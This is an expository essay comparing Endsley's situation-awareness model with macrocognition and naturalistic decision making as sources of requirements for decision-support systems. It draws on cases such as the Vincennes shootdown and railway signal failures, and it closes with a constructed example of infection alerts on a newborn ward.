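# Situation awareness and macrocognition as requirements for automated decision-support systems

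## The two frameworks and where they came from

Situation awareness and macrocognition are ideas from human factors research, the field that studies how people work with machines. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Macrocognition is the thinking people do in real work, such as detecting a problem, making sense of it, changing a plan and coordinating with others. Designers use both to work out what a decision-support system has to do.

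Both frameworks address the problem that people can misjudge a situation even when their system has the correct data. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the advanced Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. As Klein and Wright recount in *Macrocognition* (2016), the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly tracked the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

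A decision-support system is software that assesses a situation or recommends an action but leaves some of the decision to a person. Examples include a program that warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis and one that proposes a new heading to an air traffic controller. The operator is the person who uses the advice and is responsible for the outcome. Aegis can do more than advise, but that day it roughly fit this definition because it tracked the aircraft while people decided to fire.

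### Endsley's three levels

*Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, attributes several well-known accidents to a loss of situation awareness, including the Vincennes incident, Three Mile Island and the crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401 in the Everglades. By then, people in aviation had used the phrase for years without agreeing on what it meant. One writer had defined it as a "sixth sense".

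In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley gave situation awareness its lasting definition, which has three parts: perceiving the "elements in the environment" within a certain space and time, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them soon. Endsley calls these levels 1, 2 and 3. She developed the definition into a model of how people acquire situation awareness, first in a chapter of the 1994 volume and then in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. Most later work cites the 1995 version.

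An example close to one of Endsley's own is an officer in charge of air defence for a stretch of coast. At level 1, the officer perceives three aircraft on the display, with their position, height, speed and type. At level 2, the officer understands that they are on a raid against the harbour, because they are flying close together and nothing else would bring them there. At level 3, the officer projects that they will be in range of the harbour in four minutes and will come in from the north. A novice might read the same display just as accurately but miss the raid. Endsley expects this because novices can match experts at level 1 and still fall far short of them at level 2.

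The definition leaves the "elements" open on purpose. They depend on the job, so no single list fits both a pilot and a factory operator. They also change as the operator's task moves from one aircraft or subsystem to another. Awareness also takes time to build. The officer knows that the aircraft are turning only from having seen where they were a minute ago, so someone who has just sat down at the display lacks part of the picture even if every symbol on it is correct.

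### Attention, memory and mental models

Endsley's explanation of why people with good displays still miss things begins with attention. The senses first register simple properties across the whole scene at once, such as colour, movement and how close things are to each other. Whatever stands out then gets focused attention, which is limited. Endsley draws on a study by the Air Force researcher Fracker, who found that pilots directed their limited attention to whatever would contribute most to the task. Once the limit is reached, better awareness of some elements can mean worse awareness of others. This is a problem for designers of automated advisers, because an alert that makes one aircraft more noticeable may reduce the operator's awareness of another.

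The next constraint is working memory, the small store in which people briefly hold and manipulate information. People new to a job rely on it almost entirely to combine new readings with old ones, work out what they mean, predict what follows and choose a response. Fracker thought working memory was the main limit on situation awareness.

Experience provides a way around it. People who know a job well have a mental model, a lasting understanding of how a system or process works. They use it to build a situation model, their current picture of a particular situation. The officer uses a mental model of how air raids generally unfold to build a situation model of these three aircraft now. Endsley uses "situation model" and "situation awareness" to mean the same thing.

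For the workings of a mental model, Endsley's chapter borrows a formal account from the psychologist John Holland and colleagues. Let *s* be the state of the world. People cannot deal with *s* in all its detail, so a categorising function *P* maps it into the coarser terms of the model, where many different states of the world count as the same thing ("fighters in attack formation"). The world changes according to some rule *T*. The model has its own rule of change, *T′*. A good model is one in which

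*T′*(*P*(*s*)) ≈ *P*(*T*(*s*)),

so that predicting inside the model gives about the same answer as waiting and then categorising what really happened. People learn by making this comparison over and over. When it comes out wrong, they refine the categories or the rule of change. Where they lack a detail, the model fills in a default value.

The formalism separates two kinds of doubt that are easily confused. The officer may be unsure about *P* (are these really fighters?) or about *T′* (would fighters like these attack?). A single confidence figure from a machine adviser does not show which of the two is in doubt.

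A mental model lets an experienced operator work quickly. Recognising a pattern brings to mind its meaning, a forecast and often the usual response, with little demand on working memory. But practised responses depend less on feedback, so the operator may be slow to notice that a case is different. Endsley adds that people who act in this automatic way can usually report what they saw but not how they got from there to a decision. When asked for reasons, they construct plausible ones, so an adviser built from the rules experts give may not reflect how they actually decide.

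An operator's goals direct attention, so an officer guarding a harbour looks for aircraft that threaten it. Endsley calls this top-down, or goal-driven, processing. In bottom-up, or data-driven, processing, the operator notices a pattern in the data which shows that the plan no longer fits or that another goal has become more urgent. Operators need both, but stress tends to upset the balance because people narrow their attention to a few central things and settle on an answer before they have looked at everything available. Endsley warns that in emergencies, something outside the supposed central task often causes the deaths.

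Expectations affect perception in a similar way. People perceive things faster when they know in advance where they will appear and what they will look like, and they interpret what they see according to what they expect. This usually helps, but it also makes an operator who expects an attack quicker to interpret what they see as one. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist who wrote in the same 1994 volume, doubted that operators are ever wholly without awareness and thought that faulty pictures cause far more trouble than missing ones. The Vincennes incident fits his view rather well.

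### Awareness, decision and performance

Endsley distinguishes situation awareness from the decision that follows it, and both from performance. An officer can understand a raid perfectly and still respond badly because of poor training or a wrong procedure. Luck can also produce a good result for an officer who badly misunderstands the raid. A good outcome therefore does not prove that the operator understood the situation. For example, an operator may accept correct advice from a machine without understanding the situation at all.

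Separating awareness from performance would matter little in practice if the two were unconnected. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies research review from a committee that Endsley chaired, cites her meta-analysis, which found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, across many domains including military aviation and command and control. This is decent support for a link, but the count doesn't include studies that looked for one and found nothing.

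### How awareness fails

Endsley also sorted awareness errors by level. One version of this taxonomy, the table *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors* in a German study of anaesthesia incidents, lists ten kinds of error. The examples below apply them to the air defence officer.

| Level | Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Perception | Data not available | No radar covers the sector |
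| | Data hard to detect or discriminate | Clutter hides the aircraft on the screen |
| | Failure to monitor or observe data | The aircraft is on the screen and nobody looks |
| | Misperception of data | The officer reads a climb as a descent |
| | Memory loss | The officer read the height and has forgotten it |
| 2 Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | A newcomer does not know what this formation is for |
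| | Wrong mental model | The officer interprets a rescue flight as a raid |
| | Over-reliance on default values | The officer assumes the usual weapons; these aircraft carry others |
| 3 Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | The officer cannot tell what the formation will do next |
| | Over-projection of current trends | The officer assumes a straight course just before a turn |

Debra Jones and Endsley applied the taxonomy to aviation incident reports in 1996 and placed 76% of the awareness errors at level 1, meaning that people had not taken in the information correctly. Errors in making sense of the information were much less common, and errors in projection were rarer still.

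In medicine, unlike aviation, perception errors were only slightly more common than comprehension errors. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which two experts independently reviewed 200 reports from a German system to which hospital staff submit critical incidents. They found an awareness error in 81.5% of the cases. Errors of perception accounted for 38.0% of all cases, comprehension for 31.5% and projection for 12.0%. The aviation figure is a share of errors, so the comparable medical figures are shares of the 163 cases with an awareness error, which are 47% for perception, 39% for comprehension and 15% for projection.

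If that difference is real, better alarms and clearer displays would address most of the aviation errors but less than half of the anaesthesia ones. Anaesthetists would also need help interpreting readings they have already seen.

Neither study is strong evidence, however. People choose which incidents to report, and reviewers who already know that something went wrong tend to find an error somewhere. Incident files also leave out the times when someone made the same mistake and nothing happened. The levels are also hard to separate. In Endsley's model, the mental model directs attention, so an operator with the wrong mental model will look in the wrong place. A reviewer could fairly classify that as a failure to monitor (level 1) or a wrong mental model (level 2). The large share of errors attributed to perception may therefore include many misunderstandings.

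### From naturalistic decision making to macrocognition

Endsley assembled her model largely from parts that laboratory psychologists had already studied, such as attention and working memory. Other researchers started from the workplace instead. In 1995, Pietro Carlo Cacciabue and Erik Hollnagel, who were building computer simulations of how operators think, used the word "macro-cognition" for the study of cognition in realistic tasks. They described the approach as "more concerned with human performance under actual working conditions than with controlled experiments" (quoted in Hutton's 2019 handbook chapter, *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise*).

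The larger source was a movement called naturalistic decision making. Klein and Wright trace it to several researchers who independently began to study decisions at work in the 1980s. Judith Orasanu of the US Army Research Institute funded some of them and brought them together, and in 1989 about 30 people met at a workshop to prepare a book. The Navy sent representatives. The Vincennes had shot down the airliner a year before, and the Navy was about to start its own research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

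The title of the second chapter in Klein's edited collection *Decision Making in Action* (1993) calls classical decision theory an inappropriate standard for "evaluating and aiding" most human decision making. In classical theory, people list their options, estimate the consequences and pick the best option. The contributors had been studying experienced people who worked with vague goals, high stakes and organisational constraints, and many of those people did none of these things.

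Members of the movement were soon studying how people plan, spot trouble and cope with uncertainty, as well as how they make decisions. In 2000, Gary Klein and two colleagues adopted "macrocognition" as the name for all of these activities. They contrasted it with microcognition, the study of the components of thinking, such as the capacity of working memory or whether attention works on one item at a time. A typical microcognitive experiment gives students an unfamiliar task so that past experience cannot affect the result. Macrocognition researchers usually want to study that experience, so they watch nurses, pilots and fire commanders at work and interview them about hard cases.

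Klein, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *Macrocognition*, set out the range as a wheel with two kinds of entry. Six are functions, the things people achieve:

- making decisions in natural settings
- making sense of a situation
- planning
- adapting and replanning
- detecting problems
- coordinating

The others are processes that support the functions: maintaining common ground (the knowledge and assumptions that parties to joint work share and keep up to date), developing mental models, mentally simulating events and building stories about them, managing uncertainty, managing attention, and spotting opportunities that can be turned into a course of action. Hutton warns that the list is incomplete and keeps changing. A version that Klein, Hoffman and Militello published in *Naturalistic Decision Making + Macrocognition* (2016) has eight entries and drops the division into functions and processes.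 The list is best used as a checklist of work that a new system might disturb, and nobody has shown that the mind is divided this way.

The 2000 definition of macrocognition includes situation awareness as one function among many, alongside planning and problem detection. But Endsley's levels describe what an operator knows at a given moment, while macrocognition focuses more on what the operator does, especially when the situation stops making sense. The data-frame theory of sensemaking, for instance, began as an account of what people do after a surprise.

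Some laboratory researchers were unconvinced. When members of the movement presented their work in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* in 2001, 16 commentaries followed, and their common theme was that the field needed more rigorous and controlled methods. Klein and Wright write "Guilty as charged" and concede that macrocognition researchers care less about testing hypotheses than about formulating useful models, and less about precision than about plausibility. They argue that field researchers find things that laboratory researchers miss, and they have one very good example.

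### Recognition-primed decisions

In the mid-1980s the US Army wanted to know how commanders decide well under time pressure. Commanders in battle are hard to observe, so Klein and his colleagues studied experienced fire commanders, the officers who direct crews at the scene of a fire. The researchers expected to learn how the commanders generated options and chose among them. Hutton reports that, across 156 decision points, the commanders compared options in only 12%. In 80% they matched the situation to ones they had met before and did what had worked then.

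The resulting model, called recognition-primed decision making, has three variations. In the simplest, the commander recognises a familiar kind of fire and orders the usual response. In the second, something does not fit, such as flames that have not died down after the crew has poured water on them for a while. The commander then has to diagnose the situation by looking for a better match or building a story that explains what has happened. In the third, the situation is clear but the response looks doubtful, so the commander imagines carrying it out, for example by picturing what would happen after the crew went in by the back stairs. The commander gives the order if the plan works in imagination, and otherwise adjusts it or drops it and considers the next one.

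The commander still deliberates a good deal, both to understand the situation and to test plans one at a time, and stops at the first plan that will work. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting the first workable option satisficing, as opposed to searching for the best one.

Klein and his co-authors later noticed that the model combines three mental shortcuts already familiar from laboratory work: judging by what comes easily to mind, by resemblance, and by imagining how events would unfold. Decades of research on the separate shortcuts had not found the combination, which is a strong argument for field research and the best one the movement has.

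The original numbers come largely from interviews after the event, and Endsley's point about automatic decisions is a reason to doubt them. If people cannot reliably report how they reached a decision, a commander might weigh two options in a moment and remember only the chosen one. However, other teams have reported supporting results with military leaders, firefighters and managers of offshore oil platforms, and experiments support the claim that the first option experienced people think of can be a plausible one. The model applies to people with relevant experience and may break down in truly novel situations. Klein himself has suggested that it lacks an account of how people come up with options.

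### What the frameworks ask of a machine adviser

A designer who starts from situation awareness asks what the operator has to know. The system should present the elements that matter for the operator's goals, combine them so that their meaning is clear, and help the operator forecast what will happen next. Endsley's chapter states the last two requirements explicitly, and they rule out a screen that shows every reading but leaves the operator to combine them and make the forecast. The operator also has to be aware of the system, since it is part of the situation. The National Academies want research on how to keep people aware of an AI system's status and goals, the validity of its data, its confidence and what it will do next. An operator who only monitors such a system can also lose awareness of the rest of the situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

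A designer who starts from macrocognition asks what the operator has to do and whether the system makes it easier or harder. Klein and colleagues warned in 2003 that engineers who begin with a mistaken view of cognition can build systems that degrade performance. A ranked list of options is a likely example, because it helps operators compare options, which fire commanders did in 12% of their decisions, but offers little help with recognising the situation or checking whether a plan will work.

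That argument is good but incomplete. The fire commanders' habits are evidence of what experienced people do when time is short. They do not establish that nobody should compare options, and a computer can compare them quickly. In slower work, or for an operator without 15 years of experience, a ranked list may be what the operator needs. The safer conclusion is that a system should offer more than a ranked list.

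For the Vincennes, the first framework would have required a display on which nobody could mistake a climb for a descent. The second would have required a way for the crew to notice that the aircraft's climb didn't fit well with an attack, and to consider what else the aircraft might be.

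## Choosing a framework for the job at hand

A requirements document tells builders and testers what a new system has to do. Situation awareness and macrocognition lead to different requirements. Both frameworks have critics, whose objections help designers spot requirements that sound good but don't commit anyone to anything.

### Lost awareness as an explanation

After an accident, investigators often conclude that the operator lost situation awareness. If their only evidence for this is the accident itself, the explanation is circular, because they infer the loss of awareness from the operator's error and then use it to explain that error.

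The psychologist John Flach raised this objection in *Situation Awareness* (Flach, 1995), which appeared in *Human Factors* the same year as Endsley's model. He called the concept, when used as a cause, a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would eventually hold back research. He did think it useful as a description, because a description leaves researchers free to look for causes in the design of the machine.

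A railway case that Klein and Wright describe shows the difference. Locomotive engineers kept driving past stop signals, and some of their trains crashed. Inattention seemed the obvious cause, and one response was a programme called "Keep the Focus". Researchers then interviewed the engineers and watched them work. Each signal had several lights, including a red one that never went off, so the engineers could learn nothing from seeing red. As traffic grew, signals for different tracks had ended up so close together that engineers could not always tell which one was theirs. Trains had also become longer, which left some signals behind the cab and out of sight. The engineers had probably lost awareness, but nobody could have worked out from that diagnosis what was wrong with the signals.

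Endsley's separation of awareness from performance offers a way to avoid circular reasoning. A researcher who pauses a simulation and asks what the operator knows, before anything has gone wrong, has evidence that does not depend on the outcome. Flach's charge of circularity therefore applies to many accident reports but not to experiments that measure awareness separately, though such tests have other problems.

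Careless use of the phrase "loss of situation awareness" can do harm. According to *Situation awareness*, on the practitioners' site Human Factors 101, the phrase has almost become another way of saying "human error" and has sometimes led to undeserved blame and punishment. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has written of an operator who went to prison after prosecutors argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness.

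A requirements document should therefore never contain "the operator shall maintain situation awareness", because that makes the operator responsible for the designer's job. For the railway, a proper requirement would be that an engineer in the cab can tell which signal belongs to the train's track in time to stop.

### Is it only a folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a broader attack on folk models, by which they meant everyday notions that pass for scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency, the supposed carelessness of people who watch reliable automation, but they also had situation awareness in mind. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also thought that no observation could refute these models, and that people easily apply them to situations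 they were never meant to cover.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, citing a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings, and can distinguish it from performance. They also argued that the concept is falsifiable. In their view, a good concept should predict performance and lead to testable design recommendations.

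Dekker has since replied that a large number of studies proves little, because researchers who adopt a model go on to collect exactly the data it requires. He is right that the number proves little, but a study that tests whether awareness predicts performance can come out negative, so at least that part of the concept can be refuted. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, still strongly endorsed the concept's usefulness in applied work.

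The complaint about labels is harder to dismiss, at least where people buy and test systems. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) report in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that "maintaining or improving" situational awareness is a common requirement for systems under test, but testers have no single standard method or metric for it. Without one, a supplier could claim that almost any new screen meets the requirement.

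A 2011 US Federal Aviation Administration test standard for pilots is better because a candidate can clearly fail it. The candidate has to be able to tell the examiner, at any time during the flight, its current and future status, including weather, terrain, traffic, fuel and the state of the aircraft. A requirement for a decision-support system needs the same kind of list, drawn up for that system's operators.

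### Levels that are not stages

Because Endsley numbered her levels, many readers took them for a sequence in which people perceive everything, then understand it, then forecast. If the model did work that way, it would describe experts poorly. Klein and Wright say their field has given up the idea that people build understanding up from data, since experienced people use their mental models to decide what counts as data.

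In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argued that this and other criticisms rest on misreadings of her model. Her earlier account of mental models and goals supports her on the order of the levels. An air defence officer who has recognised a raid may start searching for escorts that are not yet on the screen, so understanding comes before perception. The level numbers describe how far someone's awareness goes, and a person can reach a given level in several ways.

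Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, who are among Endsley's critics, agree in *State-of-Science*, a review of the competing models, that her model is not linear. They add that its numbering, and the way it has often been applied, did nothing to prevent people from misreading it as linear.

A designer who makes the same mistake might build separate screens for the readings, their interpretation and the forecast, and expect the operator to visit them in order. A better requirement would be that the operator can go straight from the forecast to the readings behind it, and can see which values came from a sensor and which the software assumed.

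### Whose awareness counts

Endsley's model places awareness in a person's head, while *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton and colleagues, 2006) places it in the whole system of people and devices. In their view, each person or device holds only part of the awareness that a complex job needs. Each part is shaped by its holder's task, and the parts have to be compatible but need not be the same. The system keeps its awareness up to date through what the theory calls transactions, which are exchanges between people, between devices, and between people and devices.

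In the later review, Stanton and colleagues apply this to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not understand why, or realize that the aircraft was stalling. Stanton and colleagues argue that the system lost situation awareness, whereas the usual verdict would be that the pilot flying lost it. In their account, the system lost it through a series of failed exchanges that began between two devices, when the tubes sent false data to the cockpit.

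Endsley rejects this use of the word. "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else", she writes, and she regards displays and reports as sources of awareness. Her practical worry is that if awareness can be anywhere in the system, a designer might think it enough for some component to hold the vital fact, even if the decision-maker does not know it. That isn't quite fair to the theory, which requires the right information to reach the right agent at the right time, but it is a reasonable fear about how a hurried designer would use the theory.

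An example that Stanton and colleagues take from the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins illustrates the dispute. An airliner coming in to land must slow in steps, in this case from 245 knots to 227, 177, 152 and finally 128. As it slows, the pilots extend the flaps and slats on the wings, and the speed has to match each setting to avoid undue stress on the wings. The correct speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so before the descent the pilots work out the weight, look up the speeds in a booklet and mark them on the airspeed dial with small pointers called speed bugs. After that they no longer need to remember the speeds. A pilot who had to recite them during the descent would probably fail, but could name the flap and slat settings, which are the same on every approach.

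Suppose that software calculates the speeds a pilot needs and recommends them. A designer who follows Endsley might show the next speed as a number, along with the aircraft weight used to calculate it and the speed after that. To test the display, the designer would ask pilots what speed they need next and why. A designer who follows Stanton would have the software mark the speeds on the dial, where both pilots can see them, and might leave out the numbers. The test would then trace the information through the system, checking whether the software gets the correct weight, whether the marks appear in the right places, and whether the pilots act on each mark in time.

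The marks on the dial are probably better for an ordinary landing, because the pilots don't have to remember the speeds at a busy moment. They are much worse when someone has entered the wrong weight. Every mark is then wrong, and because both pilots are using the same marks, nobody will notice the error unless they have a rough idea of what the speeds should be. So the designer should put the exact speeds on the dial, and also require that the pilots can see the weight the software used and know roughly which speeds go with it.

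The same reasoning applies to decision-support systems in general. The operator is responsible for the outcome, but cannot reject wrong advice if the knowledge needed to do so exists only inside the device that gave it. Endsley's individual standard therefore has to stay in the document even where the distributed view shaped most of the design. Flach's circularity problem also applies to the distributed view. Saying that the system lost awareness explains a crash no better than saying that the pilot did, until someone identifies which exchange of information failed.

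Endsley allows one exception, for an artefact that is itself a "cognizant and independent decision maker". AI systems have made that exception less remote. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that such machines cannot share awareness with people. One of their reasons is that the machines cannot reason about what would happen if things were different, but current AI models do this routinely. Another is that the machines lack any feedback resembling pain and pleasure, and this is harder to judge. Without settling whether a machine is aware of anything, a designer can still specify in the document what information the software holds, what it passes on and what the operator must know.

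### A state or a process

In 2006, Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman distinguished situation awareness, a state of knowledge that a person has reached, from sensemaking, the process of reaching it. They described sensemaking as a continuing effort to understand how people, places and events are connected, so as to anticipate what will happen and act on it. Someone who studies sensemaking therefore also looks at the strategies people use and the obstacles they face.

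Endsley's definition blurs the distinction between product and process. She says situation awareness is a product, separate from the processes that lead to it, but Salmon and colleagues, in *What Really Is Going on?* (2007), point out that perception, understanding and projection could all be names of processes. Their complaint about the wording is fair, but it is easy to fix by defining the product as whatever the operator has perceived, understood and projected.

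The distinction matters most to a designer when nobody yet knows the right answer. For example, software might warn a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis. A requirement about the nurse's state of knowledge might be that the nurse knows that the patient's temperature has been rising since noon, what the warning means, and how soon the patient could get worse. A requirement about the process might be that the nurse can find the readings that do not fit sepsis, compare sepsis with another explanation, such as a drug reaction, and see which test would tell them apart.

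To check what the nurse knows, a tester needs a correct answer to compare it with. According to Stanton and colleagues, the unspoken assumptions of the individual models include a true state of affairs that can be known and an expert or accepted standard that can define good awareness. Both assumptions hold for the temperature, but they may not hold for an open diagnosis until days later. In the meantime, a nurse who has absorbed every detail of a mistaken warning could score well.

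Someone testing the process would use a case that changes partway through. The patient looks septic at first, a later result suggests a different diagnosis, and the tester records how long the nurse keeps to the original one. This takes more work to set up than a question about temperature, and a single run provides less information, because the nurse may change the diagnosis for the wrong reason.

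### The case against macrocognition

Macrocognition has weaknesses too, most obviously that its proponents have never agreed on what it includes. The 2003 wheel was only one version. *A hybrid computational approach to anticipate individuals in sequential problem solving*, a 2023 paper on AI that helps people solve problems, names only problem detection, situation assessment, attention management and uncertainty management as important, leaving out planning and coordination. It credits these four to Klein and Wright. Fiore and Wiltshire, in *Technology as Teammate* (2016), describe macrocognition through general ideas about thinking, such as that it is spread across people and machines and that artefacts help with nearly every part of it.

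Two suppliers could both promise to "support macrocognition" and deliver systems with almost nothing in common, so a designer has to name the macrocognitive function, the people who perform it and the point in the job where it becomes difficult.

Laurent and Bianchi (2016), in *Macrocognition through the Multiscale Enaction Model (MEM) Lens*, question whether macrocognition should exist as a category. They argue that microcognition, like macrocognition, is complex and changing, although supporters of the category tend to describe it as a set of fixed building blocks. They also argue that the two scales affect each other. For example, a family's social and economic position can alter how people judge the size of an object in a laboratory, and the temperature of a room can alter what a consumer chooses. Laurent and Bianchi want researchers to move between scales as the problem requires.

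They are probably right about the theory. In practice, a design team that studies how controllers coordinate should also check whether tired controllers can read the screen.

A more serious problem is that macrocognition makes few sharp predictions. Klein and Wright admit that it deals with tasks that have no correct solution, which makes performance hard to evaluate. The recognition-primed model is a partial exception, since researchers can test whether experienced people's first options are workable. But it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the advice to "support sensemaking".

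The defence of macrocognition is that it is good at finding requirements, whatever its faults as a theory. Klein and Wright offer the railway study as an example of the approach, and the study found faults specific enough for engineers to fix and for anyone to check afterwards. Both work for companies built around these methods, and people who promote a method tend to report its successes. Still, a red light that never goes off is a fault regardless of the theory used to find it. A designer can use macrocognition to find where the work is hard, then write each requirement so that a test could show whether the system meets it.

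### Matching the framework to the job

Stanton and colleagues conclude that no model of situation awareness is best everywhere. They recommend an individual model for work that is stable, has accepted standards and depends on one person, such as a pilot's pre-flight checklist. They recommend the distributed model for work that is spread over many people and devices and has no fixed standard of good awareness. Their recommendations do not cover macrocognition, but it suits work where the main difficulty is working out what is going on or changing a plan.

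The time available is a weaker guide. When an operator has only minutes, what they know at that moment matters a great deal. Over several weeks, people can look things up, and they are more likely to fail because of an outdated plan or a colleague who never heard about a change. But fire commanders also work under time pressure, so short deadlines do not rule out macrocognition.

Many jobs fit several rows of the table below. The nurse with the sepsis warning works with known vital signs and an uncertain diagnosis, and hands the patient over at the end of the shift, so the designer would need all three approaches for different parts of the system.

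| Feature of the job | Framework it favours | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Known situations with an agreed right answer | Endsley's three levels | The pilot can state how much fuel is on board and whether it is enough for the flight |
| Novel or ambiguous situations | Macrocognition, especially sensemaking | The nurse can find the readings that count against the software's diagnosis |
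| One operator who makes the decision | Endsley's three levels | The air defence officer knows which aircraft threaten the harbour and when they will be in range |
| Many people and devices, each with part of the picture | Distributed situation awareness, plus Endsley's levels for whoever answers for the outcome | When the autopilot disconnects, it gives both pilots the reason |
| Minutes to decide | Endsley's three levels, with recognition-primed decision making for experienced operators | The fire commander can see at a glance whether the fire is responding to water |
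| Days or weeks to decide | Macrocognition, especially replanning and coordinating | When an assumption behind the plan fails, the planners can see which steps depended on it |

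## Deriving information requirements from the operator's goals

A requirement such as "the pilot can state how much fuel is on board" is easy to write once someone has worked out that the pilot needs to know about fuel. For a new system, someone has to work out everything the operator needs to know. Endsley's goal-directed task analysis does this by deriving information requirements from the operator's goals and decisions. Debra Jones and Endsley describe the method step by step in a section of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005), a handbook on studying expert work.

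An ordinary task analysis records what operators do. Endsley, Farley and colleagues (1998), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots*, started from two existing analyses of this kind. These mostly described how pilots carry out tasks on particular aircraft, and contained little about why pilots do them or how they combine information from the displays. Such descriptions also go out of date when the equipment changes. A goal-directed analysis leaves out the order of the steps and identifies what the operator would ideally know, even if no current instrument can supply it.

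### Goals, decisions and information

The analysts first read manuals and job descriptions so that they don't use an expert's time on things they could have looked up. Hoffman's example is asking an interpreter of aerial photographs what limestone is. They then interview experienced operators one at a time, because in a group one talkative person can keep the others from speaking. Jones and Endsley recommend two interviewers and sessions of at most two hours.

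Hoffman recommends using more than one kind of evidence to identify experts, such as career history, measured performance and colleagues' opinions. He would also interview the people who depend on the operator's work, because a tool for weather forecasters has failed if it does not help them serve the pilots who use the forecasts.

The analysts build a hierarchy from their notes, with one overall goal at the top, usually three to six main goals below it, and subgoals under those. A goal must require thought and must not mention equipment. For example, predicting what the enemy will do is a goal, but filling in a report is a task. Crews in automated and older cockpits may navigate quite differently, but both need to know where the aircraft is and how far it is off course.

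Under each subgoal, the analysts write the decisions as questions. Jones and Endsley advise against yes-or-no questions and rule out questions that ask for a single fact. By this standard, whether a commander has all the necessary information about the enemy's options is a bad question, but how those options will affect the commander's own objectives is a good one, because the answer combines several pieces of information. The rule can be hard to follow, and a diagram in the same text contains the yes-or-no question "Can I safely deploy my assets?"

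Finally, the analysts list the information that each decision needs at levels 1, 2 and 3, again without saying where it comes from. Experts often answer with raw data, so the interviewer asks what they use it for. A pilot who says "altitude" may need it to judge how far the aircraft is from its assigned altitude and from the ground, both level 2. An officer who says "enemy strengths" has started at too high a level, so the interviewer asks what indicates those strengths. Some items fit two levels. The distance between two aircraft is level 2 if it means the current distance and level 3 if it means the distance in a few minutes. Jones and Endsley tell analysts not to worry much about this, since the levels are mainly a reminder to ask how people use the information.

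### Checking the result

In later interviews, the analysts show an expert only one section of the draft chart, because the whole chart tends to overwhelm people, and ask what else the expert would need to know. They revise the draft before showing it to anyone else. The work often takes three to ten sessions. A larger group of experts then looks for errors and gaps. If one of them never uses an item but others do, the item stays in, since that person may never have faced a situation where it was needed.

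The analysts can also watch experienced people at work or in a simulator and check whether the analysis accounts for everything they do and all the information they look up. This is probably better than review for finding omissions, because a reviewer can easily agree with everything in a long document without noticing what is missing.

Turning interview notes into a hierarchy is the least certain part of the method. Jones and Endsley suggest sorting the notes into categories, one to a page, but they describe the choice of goals as an art and admit to a fair degree of subjectivity. In a forum post, *Goal Directed Task Analysis* (2024), a practitioner who had found no details in the published studies asked how colleagues had done it. Two competent teams could easily build different hierarchies from the same interviews. That would do little harm if both hierarchies had the same information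 at the bottom, so the reviewers should spend most of their time checking that information.

### A constructed example: infection alerts on a newborn ward

This example is invented, and a real hospital would need its own interviews. A nurse looks after four babies, most of them premature. An AI system takes heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen from the babies' monitors, along with temperatures and test results that the staff enter. When it estimates that a baby's risk of serious infection has passed a threshold, it sends an alert to the nurse's phone. The nurse can examine the baby and call a doctor, who decides about tests and antibiotics. An infected newborn can become very ill within hours, but the early signs are vague and can have other causes.

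It is tempting to write the goal as "respond to infection alerts". But that is a task, and an analysis built on it would miss every infected baby for whom no alert came. The nurse's actual goal is the same with or without the system:

- **Main goal:** keep the babies from coming to harm through infection
- **Subgoal 1:** recognise early that a baby may have an infection
  - *Decision:* what best explains the change in this baby?
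- **Subgoal 2:** get a sick baby treated in time
  - *Decision:* how soon does this baby need a doctor?

"Is the baby infected?" would be a poor choice of decision because it is a yes/no question that the nurse often can't answer until test results come back.

| Decision | Level | What the nurse must know about the baby | What the nurse must know about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What best explains the change in this baby? | 1 | Temperature, heart rate, pauses in breathing, colour, feeding and activity over the past day; the incubator's temperature | Whether there is an alert and when it began; which readings the system has, how old they are and which are missing |
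| | 2 | How far each sign is from normal for this baby; which signs fit infection and which fit something else | Which readings raised the estimate; which of the nurse's own observations it leaves out |
| | 3 | How the signs should develop if the baby has an infection, and if the cause is something else | How the estimate would change if a doubtful reading turned out to be wrong |
| How soon does this baby need a doctor? | 1 | Present condition; time of the last examination; test results still to come; where the doctor is | The present estimate, the period it covers and the time of its last update |
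| | 2 | How ill the baby is and how fast it is getting worse | Whether the system is less reliable for a baby like this one |
| | 3 | The baby's likely condition by the time a doctor could arrive | Whether the system will send another alert if the baby gets worse |

The requirements about the baby would be the same on a ward with no AI system. The analysts derive the requirements about the system afterwards, by going back through each decision and asking what the nurse would have to know about the system to use its alert. If the supplier changes the software, the analysts need to redo only the requirements about the system.

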